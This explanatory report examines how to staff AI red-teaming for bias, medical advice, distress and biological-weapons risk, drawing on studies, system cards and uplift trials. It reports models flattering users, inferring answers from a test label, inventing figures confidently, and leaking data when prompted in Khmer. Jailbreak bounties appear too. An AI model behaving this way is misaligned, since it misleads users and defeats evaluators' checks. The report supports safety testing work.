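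Annotators accepted 67% of the answers flagged in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but cautions that the testers' command of each language affected the result.

The testers' knowledge of their cultures didn't make them good experimenters. Some prompts forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects the model may simply have picked whichever group came first, and recommends repeating such questions with the order reversed.

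IMDA's summary lists next steps, such as building automated tests from the data and encouraging other countries to run similar exercises, but none of them changes any of the four models. The next round, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), brought together over 80 people from 14 countries. It tested whether applications leaked private data, so it can't show whether the biases found in 2024 have diminished. It did find a language gap again. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an application in English, but got it immediately in Khmer.

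None of these stereotypes is severe by itself. A weak safeguard in one language is more dangerous because it exposes speakers of that language to every other harm. If a chatbot directs a suicidal English speaker to a crisis line but gives a Khmer speaker a cheerful platitude, that is a severe fault, and a team that speaks only English would miss it.

### Medical advice

Bad medical advice is severe if a patient who followed it could die or suffer permanent injury. Patients often can't tell when advice is this dangerous. Suppose a man mentions his failing kidneys early in a conversation and later asks what to take for a sore back, and the model recommends an ordinary dose of ibuprofen. A developer who checks the dose against the packet will pass it because it is correct for most adults, but a doctor will remember that the man has failing kidneys, which ibuprofen can damage further.

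*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Crystal Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations and looked for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias in the answers. Six reviewers with medical training then checked the answers again.

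The reviewers judged 20.1% of 1,504 answers inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16% for GPT-4 and 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the event, answered inappropriately 20.4% of the time. Participants were trying to make the models fail, so patients would not necessarily have received inappropriate answers at those rates. OpenAI has since replaced all these models.

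A less dated result is that later models gave inappropriate answers to 21.5% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will answer a question safely because the last one did. Clinicians' prompts are worth keeping and running again on new versions, with clinicians available to read any answers that change.

Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues describe a similar exercise in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, also from 2025. At a conference on machine learning in healthcare in August 2024, participants with clinical or computing backgrounds looked for realistic clinical prompts that drew potentially harmful answers. The organisers then tried each successful prompt on all the available models, which helps to show whether a fault is specific to one model or common to several. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians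 can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical training may not recognise. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

The exercises give clear error rates but less evidence of how much the clinicians contributed, because clinical and technical people worked together. An organiser could measure this cheaply by giving the same transcripts to a few doctors and a few engineers and counting the dangerous answers each group misses. In Google DeepMind's experiment, medical professionals already did the rating for the medical rules.

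Patients are still useful as attackers. They leave out details, use the wrong names for drugs, and ask about their real worry last. A clinician's tidy case summary may never trigger the mistake the model would make with a patient. People who manage a condition every day may also catch errors about it, as with the nut allergy in NIST's meal-planning exercise.

### Distress, and the update that users liked

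On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published that May, describes the tests it had run before the release.

The new version's automated evaluations generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who regularly talk to each model before its release, thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for agreeableness, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

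A larger trial would not have helped, because people enjoy being agreed with and tend to rate it well. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, which was the wrong thing to measure. User ratings had also contributed to the problem, since OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

The doubters could tell that this version was different because they had talked to many earlier ones. They were experts in how models behave, and OpenAI does not claim that they had clinical training, so the contrast doesn't show that people with credentials do better than the public. They did not identify the problem as excessive agreeableness, so their warning was vague and easy to overrule. OpenAI later promised to give such judgements more weight and to treat problems of model behaviour as possible reasons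 to block a release.

Excessive agreeableness irritates most people, but it becomes a severe hazard when the model agrees with a user who is suicidal or believes that strangers are plotting against them. A search for harm to people in distress should count an answer as severe if it encourages or assists self-harm, strengthens a delusion that could lead to injury, or keeps someone in immediate danger from seeking help.

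OpenAI has since given clinicians a larger role. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors, who wrote ideal answers, helped define undesirable ones, and graded more than 1,800 responses on psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. By their grading, an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI chose the cases and published the results itself.

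The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If a developer hires a single psychiatrist, another psychiatrist would dispute about one in four of the answers. The developer needs at least two psychiatrists for each transcript and a way to settle disagreements, such as the third rater in Google DeepMind's experiment.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people, so even a rare fault in such conversations would affect many of them.

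Short tests will miss some of these faults. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable over long conversations. The Singapore challenge, with its three-prompt limit, and the hurried contest at DEF CON in 2023 could not have caught a model that responds well to a despairing user at first but gives in after two hours.

### What experience qualifies a tester to judge

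The case for recruiting people who have lived with a harm draws on an older debate about who counts as an expert. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that people without credentials can become experts through experience. They considered the phrase "lay expertise" a contradiction and wrote of "experience-based experts" instead.

Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain brought down fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Government scientists gave advice that took little account of how sheep graze on those hills. They would have done better to ask the farmers, who knew how the sheep graze.

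In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), Steven Epstein described a more ambitious group, AIDS activists in the United States. They knew that some patients in drug trials shared their pills, or had them analysed to find out whether they were getting a placebo. Researchers who assumed that everyone followed the rules were misreading their trials. The activists also taught themselves virology and statistics, and some gained seats on the committees that oversaw the research.

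Living with HIV taught people how patients behave in a trial, but not which drugs worked. Activists campaigned for access to dextran sulfate, for example, and researchers later found that the body barely absorbs it when swallowed. To judge whether a drug worked, activists had to learn the science, and their claims had to meet the same standard of evidence as anyone else's.

Collins and Evans similarly argue that, in general, experience is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not guarantee it, and that it covers only the subject of the experience. The KAIST participants, for example, could say with authority that an answer repeated the treatment they had received. But several reasoned that, because the model's training data came from society at large, its answers reflected what most people privately think. Most of their prompts had asked the model to be prejudiced, so its replies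 were poor evidence of public opinion. And being a target of prejudice does not give someone special insight into how a language model produces text.

Testers can also be mistaken about the harm itself. One tester in Singapore flagged an answer that suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA thought penalising the model might be unwarranted, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so one recruit can't speak for all of them. An organiser can respect a tester's experience and still ask for reasons, compare them with a second person's, and check any factual claim separately.

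### Choosing testers for each harm

Ordinary users are most valuable for showing organisers which conversations people actually have. Weidinger and colleagues sorted attacks from three red-teaming exercises, together with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable, into twenty themes. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but about 1% of the attacks in the team's own exercise and less than 1% of those from DEF CON and from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The flagged answers were not necessarily dangerous, but red teamers had largely neglected the kind of conversation in which bad medical or personal advice would appear. A developer can get such data from complaints after release, or from a trial before release in which people use the product for their own purposes.

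A large number of conversations also makes it easier to find rare faults, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, and to compare groups. Google DeepMind's large collection showed that the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men, a pattern that separate tests of race and gender would not have predicted. Paid testers from any background can supply the conversations, as long as suitable people rate them.

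People with lived experience of discrimination and cultural harms are most useful before testing starts, when they can name harms missing from the organiser's list, and afterwards, as raters. They need not make all the attacks, because outsiders with good instructions did as well in the one experiment that compared them. Sharing the attacks with outsiders also spares them some of the distress that the KAIST participants reported. If they want to attack the model themselves, as many of those participants did, the organiser should pay for counselling as well as for their time.

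Professional training is necessary when a wrong answer can look right to the person it would injure. Clinicians should set the standard for medical advice and for conversations about self-harm, and at least two should read each doubtful transcript. People who have survived a suicidal crisis can point out wording that would have made things worse but that a psychiatrist may not recognize as harmful. They can comment on written scenarios without reenacting the crisis.

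## Staffing a search for biological hazards: what specialists add

Few doctors could tell whether a model's answer about growing a dangerous virus would work, though any doctor would see the mistake in the conversation about the man with failing kidneys. Judging the virus answer takes someone who has grown viruses, preferably of that kind. Anthropic began hiring such people to probe its models in 2023, when it spent more than 150 hours on the work with biosecurity experts. In 2026, recognising dangerous answers is one of several jobs that specialists do in a biological search.

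### What only a specialist can do

Someone first has to identify which steps towards a weapon are hard, because much of the relevant science is already published and a model that explains an easy step adds almost nothing. GPT-4 saved its testers research time, but research time may not have been an attacker's main problem. OpenAI's current assumption, set out in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that novices are held up mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. For experts who want to make something new, the card lists original ideas and biological design among the obstacles. If these assumptions are wrong, OpenAI's tests measure the wrong thing, however good the questions are.

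Specialists also write the test questions. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics to write out laboratory methods they had personally used. Those who started from a published method had to change several steps so that a model could not answer by recalling it. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed the questions. A lay person could not have written them, because each one depends on having seen an experiment fail.

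Correct answers are hard to tell from plausible ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. Testers could tell these cases apart only by working out the figures again themselves.

A correct answer may not help anybody, so specialists must also judge whether it removes a real obstacle. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On a task about evading suppliers' checks on DNA orders, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it was uncertain whether the method would work in practice.

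### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June 2026 and released the same model, with extra safeguards, to everyone else as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

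The specialists mostly worked with an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so they could concentrate on its capabilities without having to get past refusals.

| Exercise | Participants | Task | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Specialists inside Anthropic and outside it, including a panel from Deloitte | Probe the model on every stage of developing a weapon | The red teamers |
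| Biological scenario trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models | Draw up a catastrophic scenario | Outside specialists, as well as the teams |
| Chemical trial | Ten PhD chemists working alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet | Plan around a new chemical agent | Outside specialists, as well as the chemists |
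| Crop protection exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models | Design a defence against an imaginary crop disease in 16 hours | Independent specialists |

Anthropic does not say how many people sat on the red-teaming panels, which used standard rubrics to score uplift and the feasibility of the resulting plan. It published the ratings in words. Chemists put the uplift at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading one. Two biologists thought the model matched or exceeded a knowledgeable specialist. The five scenario teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every team's plan had a critical gap when examined closely. The feasibility ratings are weaker evidence because the red teamers were judging scenarios they had helped to produce.

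Anthropic uses "non-expert" for the scenario teams, each of which included a biologist with a doctorate, and for the chemists in the trial. These people had experience with science but not with weapons, so their results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do.

Anthropic's own specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The company finds it hard to be sure whether any model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumed that Mythos 5 had and would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models did.

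That second conclusion depended heavily on what specialists noticed. They reported that Mythos 5 combined published ideas well but rarely produced one they considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan after detecting a flaw in it. An automatic test could hardly have shown this, because the right answer has to be set in advance and nobody can do that for an original idea. Anthropic admitted it had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's designs would work.

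In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. Later that month it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic (2026), expert red teamers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research by relying on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

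Specialists do not examine every model. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October, with automated tests only, because its larger models were more capable. This leaves experts more time for the models most likely to be dangerous, but smaller models can be better at some tasks. Haiku 5.5, for example, did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

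### Generalists who beat specialists

Three of the six biologists in the crop protection exercise were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the subject of the task. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that without AI the teams would have needed an average of about 72 working days to produce what they did in 16 hours. Anthropic considered the generalists' performance its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2, because it suggested that a generalist using the model could replace a specialist.

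Very few teams took part. Even if the two kinds of team had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. There was also no comparison group without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. Still, the result gives organisers reason to doubt that the most narrowly qualified person will always get the most from a model.

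The results from Anthropic's teams aren't evidence that a lay participant could have done the same. Every team included a biologist with a doctorate, and specialists did the grading. Anthropic says that getting a model's best scientific work still takes substantial scientific expertise and experience with language models, and often repeated attempts. For most hazards, elicitation depends mainly on practice with models, but in biology it seems to depend on scientific knowledge too. Pairing each biologist with an expert in language models, as Anthropic did, is a sensible response.

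### Three chemists and a negative verdict

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The reviewers estimate that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and they want it to recruit more.

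One expert who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can, but failure by three experts is much weaker evidence that it can't. If one expert in five would find a capability, three experts working independently would all miss it about half the time, and ten would all miss it about one time in nine.

The reviewers' other main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although outside organisations had examined other kinds of risk. The reviewers suggest letting a third party see all the unpublished evidence and ask questions about it, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports.

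### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also uses red teamers and outside testers, but the published case for its verdict on Astra, released in September 2026, relies more on work that specialists did beforehand. They wrote questions and answered them, and their scores became the standard for the model. OpenAI can run these tests on each new version without bringing the specialists back, but like any fixed set of prompts, the tests miss hazards that the questions don't cover.

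OpenAI rates a model as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The table shows four tests relevant to this rating. The threshold is the score above which OpenAI becomes concerned. It is based on the scores of the better human performers or, in the third row, on the answer experts chose most often.

| Test | Questions | People who took it | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
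|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published laboratory methods | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts, number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third row shows how refusals can hide a capability. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong answers, and 16 refusals or partial answers. Astra's raw score is below the threshold, but Astra was right on 86% of the questions it fully answered. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a deliberately high estimate, and on that basis Astra passed three of the four thresholds.

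OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High, as a precaution, and said that later laboratory studies might overturn this classification. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had asked how well such tests capture a model's potential to help an amateur make a weapon. They wrote shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, also as a precaution. Question-and-answer tests still have not settled the matter, which is one reason to run trials with novices as well.

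The next level, Critical, covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI tested for this level with four tests of biological prediction, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a figure was difficult. A different panel might have chosen lower thresholds, but on the test about a human protein, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, so the experts would have had to be far off to change the result.

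Subject experts may not notice when a test is broken. OpenAI has retired an earlier test in which a model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Its staff found from the transcripts that some versions of the model had inferred there was only one right answer from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". A protein chemist reading the scores would have had no reason to suspect this.

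### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies use the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in April 2025. PhD-level virologists, including some doctoral candidates, wrote its 322 questions and reviewed one another's. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. To get a question right, a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. On a question with six statements, a random guess has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right.

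SecureBio gave 36 virologists the questions that matched their areas and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of them.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 57% |
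| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 55.8% in OpenAI's test, 57.8% in SecureBio's |

SecureBio's figure for Astra leaves out the questions the model refused, which can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the hardest ones. In a report on a different model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had done very well on the questions they answered in two related tests, but had refused between 35% and 90% of all the questions. It also noted that human specialists often receive only a subset of the questions, so comparisons between people and models are approximate.

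The virologists' score of 22.1% understates how often they were right, because one misjudged statement means no credit for the whole question. On a question with six statements, a person who is right about each statement 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time. A model that scores 56% on such questions is right about each statement roughly 91% of the time, so it still does better than the virologists, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

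The best three models score within about two points of one another. They may have reached a temporary limit, or errors in the answer key may be limiting their scores. If the virologists who wrote the questions got some answers wrong, even a perfect model would lose marks on those.

### Judges who score lower than the model

Anthropic and OpenAI ask virologists to judge models that outscore most virologists. On the figures above, if a virologist and the model disagreed about whether a statement was true, and they made mistakes independently, the model would be right about three times in four. A reviewer who marked down every answer that seemed wrong would often penalise correct ones.

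Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A chemist can redo a calculation, and a virologist can look up a paper to see whether it supports a claim. This helps to explain how red teamers could rate Mythos 5 on par with a specialist and still catch it inventing data and making arithmetic mistakes. But checking only catches errors in claims that a reviewer thinks to check, and it takes time. An organiser should therefore let specialists use the literature, ask them to give reasons, and pay them for the time.

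Reviewers also differ in their practical laboratory experience. A virologist's 22% score is an average over several laboratory problems, while the person who wrote a question about a particular procedure has usually seen what happens when it goes wrong. To judge an answer about one procedure, an organiser should look for someone who has carried it out recently, who may well be a laboratory technician rather than a professor.

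When no reviewer knows the answer to a question, only an experiment can supply it. For OpenAI's newer tests, scientists provided laboratory measurements they had made but not published, and the model had to predict the results without seeing them. Graders check its predictions against the measurements, so they can score a model that knows more than they do. But the experiments have to be safe, so they only resemble the dangerous ones. One involved viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Specialists still have to judge how relevant a good score on such a task is to weapons.

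### What specialists expected models to do

Knowing virology does not make someone good at predicting what AI can do. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events in general. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

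Most of the specialists did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but by the time the Institute published the study, SecureBio had found that o3 already could. The superforecasters' predictions were also years too late, so general forecasting skill was no substitute for testing the model.

The specialists' mistake was about AI, with which most of them had no special experience, and it does not discredit their knowledge of biology. But it could affect a search, because a microbiologist who believes that models are years away from being useful in the laboratory may ask a few simple questions, get dull answers and stop. An organiser can easily reduce this risk by showing specialists recent test results before they start. The estimate of 1.5% deserves more caution, because human-caused epidemics on that scale are so rare that there are hardly any data to check it against.

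### Whether specialists share a blind spot

Critics can object that a small panel of specialists will share blind spots, as ten like-minded microbiologists would. Developers can reply that their threat models (accounts of who might attack and how) draw on several disciplines and government agencies as well as virologists. For instance, a former defence official knows how past weapons programmes failed, and a public health officer knows how outbreaks spread.

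Anthropic's results partly support both views. Its chemical red teamers reported that Mythos 5 was good at the practical side of planning, including matters a scientific expert would miss. A search staffed only by scientists would probably have missed them too, so it was wise to put an operations expert on each scenario team. But all five of those teams chose the same general class of biological agent. It may have been the obvious choice, or the model they all used may have steered them towards it.

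Mixing disciplines within a company does not help much if different companies rely on the same test suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology test and a test of knowledge about the outer shells of harmless viruses from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Similar verdicts from the two developers are therefore weaker evidence than similar verdicts from two separate investigations would be. Both developers also concentrate, reasonably, on the largest disasters, so a method that could kill twenty people may get little attention from either.

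Outsiders can't easily tell what the specialists have overlooked, because a detailed list of ways to cause mass death is an information hazard. An organiser with access to such lists can roughly estimate how many threats are missing by recruiting two groups of specialists separately, from different professions, and comparing the threats each group would test for. If each group names 20 threats and 16 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of 25 (20 × 20 ÷ 16), of which the groups have named 24. If only eight appear on both, the estimated total is 50, and the groups have named 32. The method assumes that the groups think independently. If they have similar training, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of missing threats will be too low.

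## Whether non-specialists add anything in biology

An organiser who suspects that two groups of specialists share a blind spot may look for help outside the subject. A person with no training in biology could contribute to a biological search in four ways. She could look for dangerous answers and report them. She could be the subject of an experiment, attempting a task while researchers measure how much a model helps her. She could use a talent for getting past a model's refusals and leave biologists to judge the output. Or she could suggest a danger that the specialists had overlooked, using knowledge from her own work that they lack. People often disagree about whether the public can help in biology because one side is thinking of novices in a trial and the other of a crowd searching for hazards.

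### Finding dangerous answers

Past open exercises give little direct evidence about whether lay people can find biological hazards. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest and of NIST's pilot excluded biological weapons, so the lack of biological findings from either doesn't show whether lay people could find one.

The evidence is better on whether novices can tell a good biological answer from a bad one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and asked how confident they were in their answers. When novices with language models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Novices with only the internet were right about 35% of the time when they said the same. Specialists may be overconfident on such hard questions too. Still, an organiser couldn't rely on a report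 from someone who is wrong more than half the time when certain.

A lay participant could ask a second model whether the first one's answer was dangerous. This idea has some merit, because on the Virology Capabilities Test novices with models scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for virologists with the internet. But models working alone usually did better than novices using them. If an organiser trusts a model to recognise danger, the organiser can run it on every transcript, and the participant's judgement adds nothing. The participant then contributes only the prompts, and in the invented biological example very few lay people thought to look in the right place.

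Lay people can reliably find one kind of fault when they test a model on biology. If a tester says he wants to hurt people and the model offers to help, he knows it should have refused, even if he can't tell whether the help would work. The developer should want to hear about this, but it probably already knows that its model should refuse such requests, and it can test thousands of them automatically.

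### Novices as subjects

Specialists can't find out whether a model helps novices by imagining that they are untrained, so studies of this need to include novices. The novices in an experiment don't have to recognise a hazard themselves, because the researchers judge what they produce.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named pathogens that scientists already worried about and outlined how someone might obtain them, usually without refusing. The paper concludes that chatbots would make such agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training, as soon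 as scientists credibly identified them.

The exercise can't support such a strong claim. It had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody knows how much the students would have found without chatbots, and nobody tried to carry out any of the steps. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which gave them a head start over most novices. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise and accept that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the process. The chatbots also left out an essential requirement for one of the pathogens, and a student without life sciences training would have had no reason to notice the omission.

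OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

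On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. With only 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI also pointed out that the usual statistical tests mainly limit false alarms, whereas missing a real danger in this field may do far more harm.

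The results don't establish that GPT-4 helped experts more than novices, because the two groups used different versions. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals. The students were also less like novices than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than it had expected.

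A person can write an excellent answer and still fail at the bench, so the next step was to test novices in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

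Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. Staff gave them safety training but no laboratory instruction, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

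| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What specialists and superforecasters had predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among the 128 people who completed the study | 62.5% | 79.7% |

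So few people finished the central tasks that the first row is weak evidence either way. If the models had truly doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% of participants to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would take more than 300 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a second analysis, which they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced success, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but these results are not independent, since the same people carried their lead from one step to the next.

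The novices' results also showed that specialists had misjudged which steps are hard. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Far more people failed at other tasks, notably assembling DNA and producing the virus, than the pilot tests had suggested. OpenAI's assumption that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back may therefore be right for some procedures and wrong for others, and a virologist who learned them twenty years ago is poorly placed to judge which.

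The specialists and superforecasters overestimated both groups, but overestimated the one with models by much more. Most of the biologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had underestimated the models themselves. The two mistakes are compatible, because a model can contain a good deal of knowledge that a novice cannot use.

The participants' records suggest why. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. People with and without models both rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think less of them, while people without became more convinced that models would have helped.

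The gains were much larger in work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' novices worked on eight sets of questions and problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each normally did one long task. Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

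The two trials' results differ partly because they tested different things. In Zhang and colleagues' computer trial, a novice who copied out a model's correct answer got full credit, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants had to use the answer to produce living cells. On the virology test in the computer trial, novices scored 27.7%. SecureBio's figure for OpenAI's o3 alone, one of the models available to them, was 43.8%, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers. The computer trial was thus close to a test of the model, with some accuracy lost when novices passed on its answers.

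One of the computer tasks, a long virology problem, was an exception. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the most relevant scientific paper, and those with models did no better than the others (53%, against 58%). The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature. If they are right, much of a model's help to novices is in finding the right source, and an organiser who supplies that source in the briefing will underestimate the model. The result is less certain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

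None of these trials used a model released after August 2025. The best models of 2026 do considerably better than o3 on the virology test, and people have had another year to practise with language models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. An organiser who wants to know what a novice could do with this year's model will have to run a new trial with new participants, because those who spent eight weeks in the laboratory are no longer novices.

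### Skilled attackers who know no biology

A person who is good at getting past safeguards can be useful without understanding the answers, as long as someone else does. OpenAI recruits both expert red teamers and biologists. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most expert red teamers can't judge how harmful a biological answer is, and most biologists have little experience exploiting a model's weaknesses.

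OpenAI has also paid outsiders for successful attacks, but has chosen who may try. In July 2025, it announced its first biology bounty, *Bio bug bounty* (2025), inviting a vetted list of trusted biological red teamers and letting others apply with their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. It kept the same rules for its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) a few weeks later. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get the model to answer all five safety questions with a single prompt. By July, OpenAI (2026) had made the contest a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. Entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement each time.

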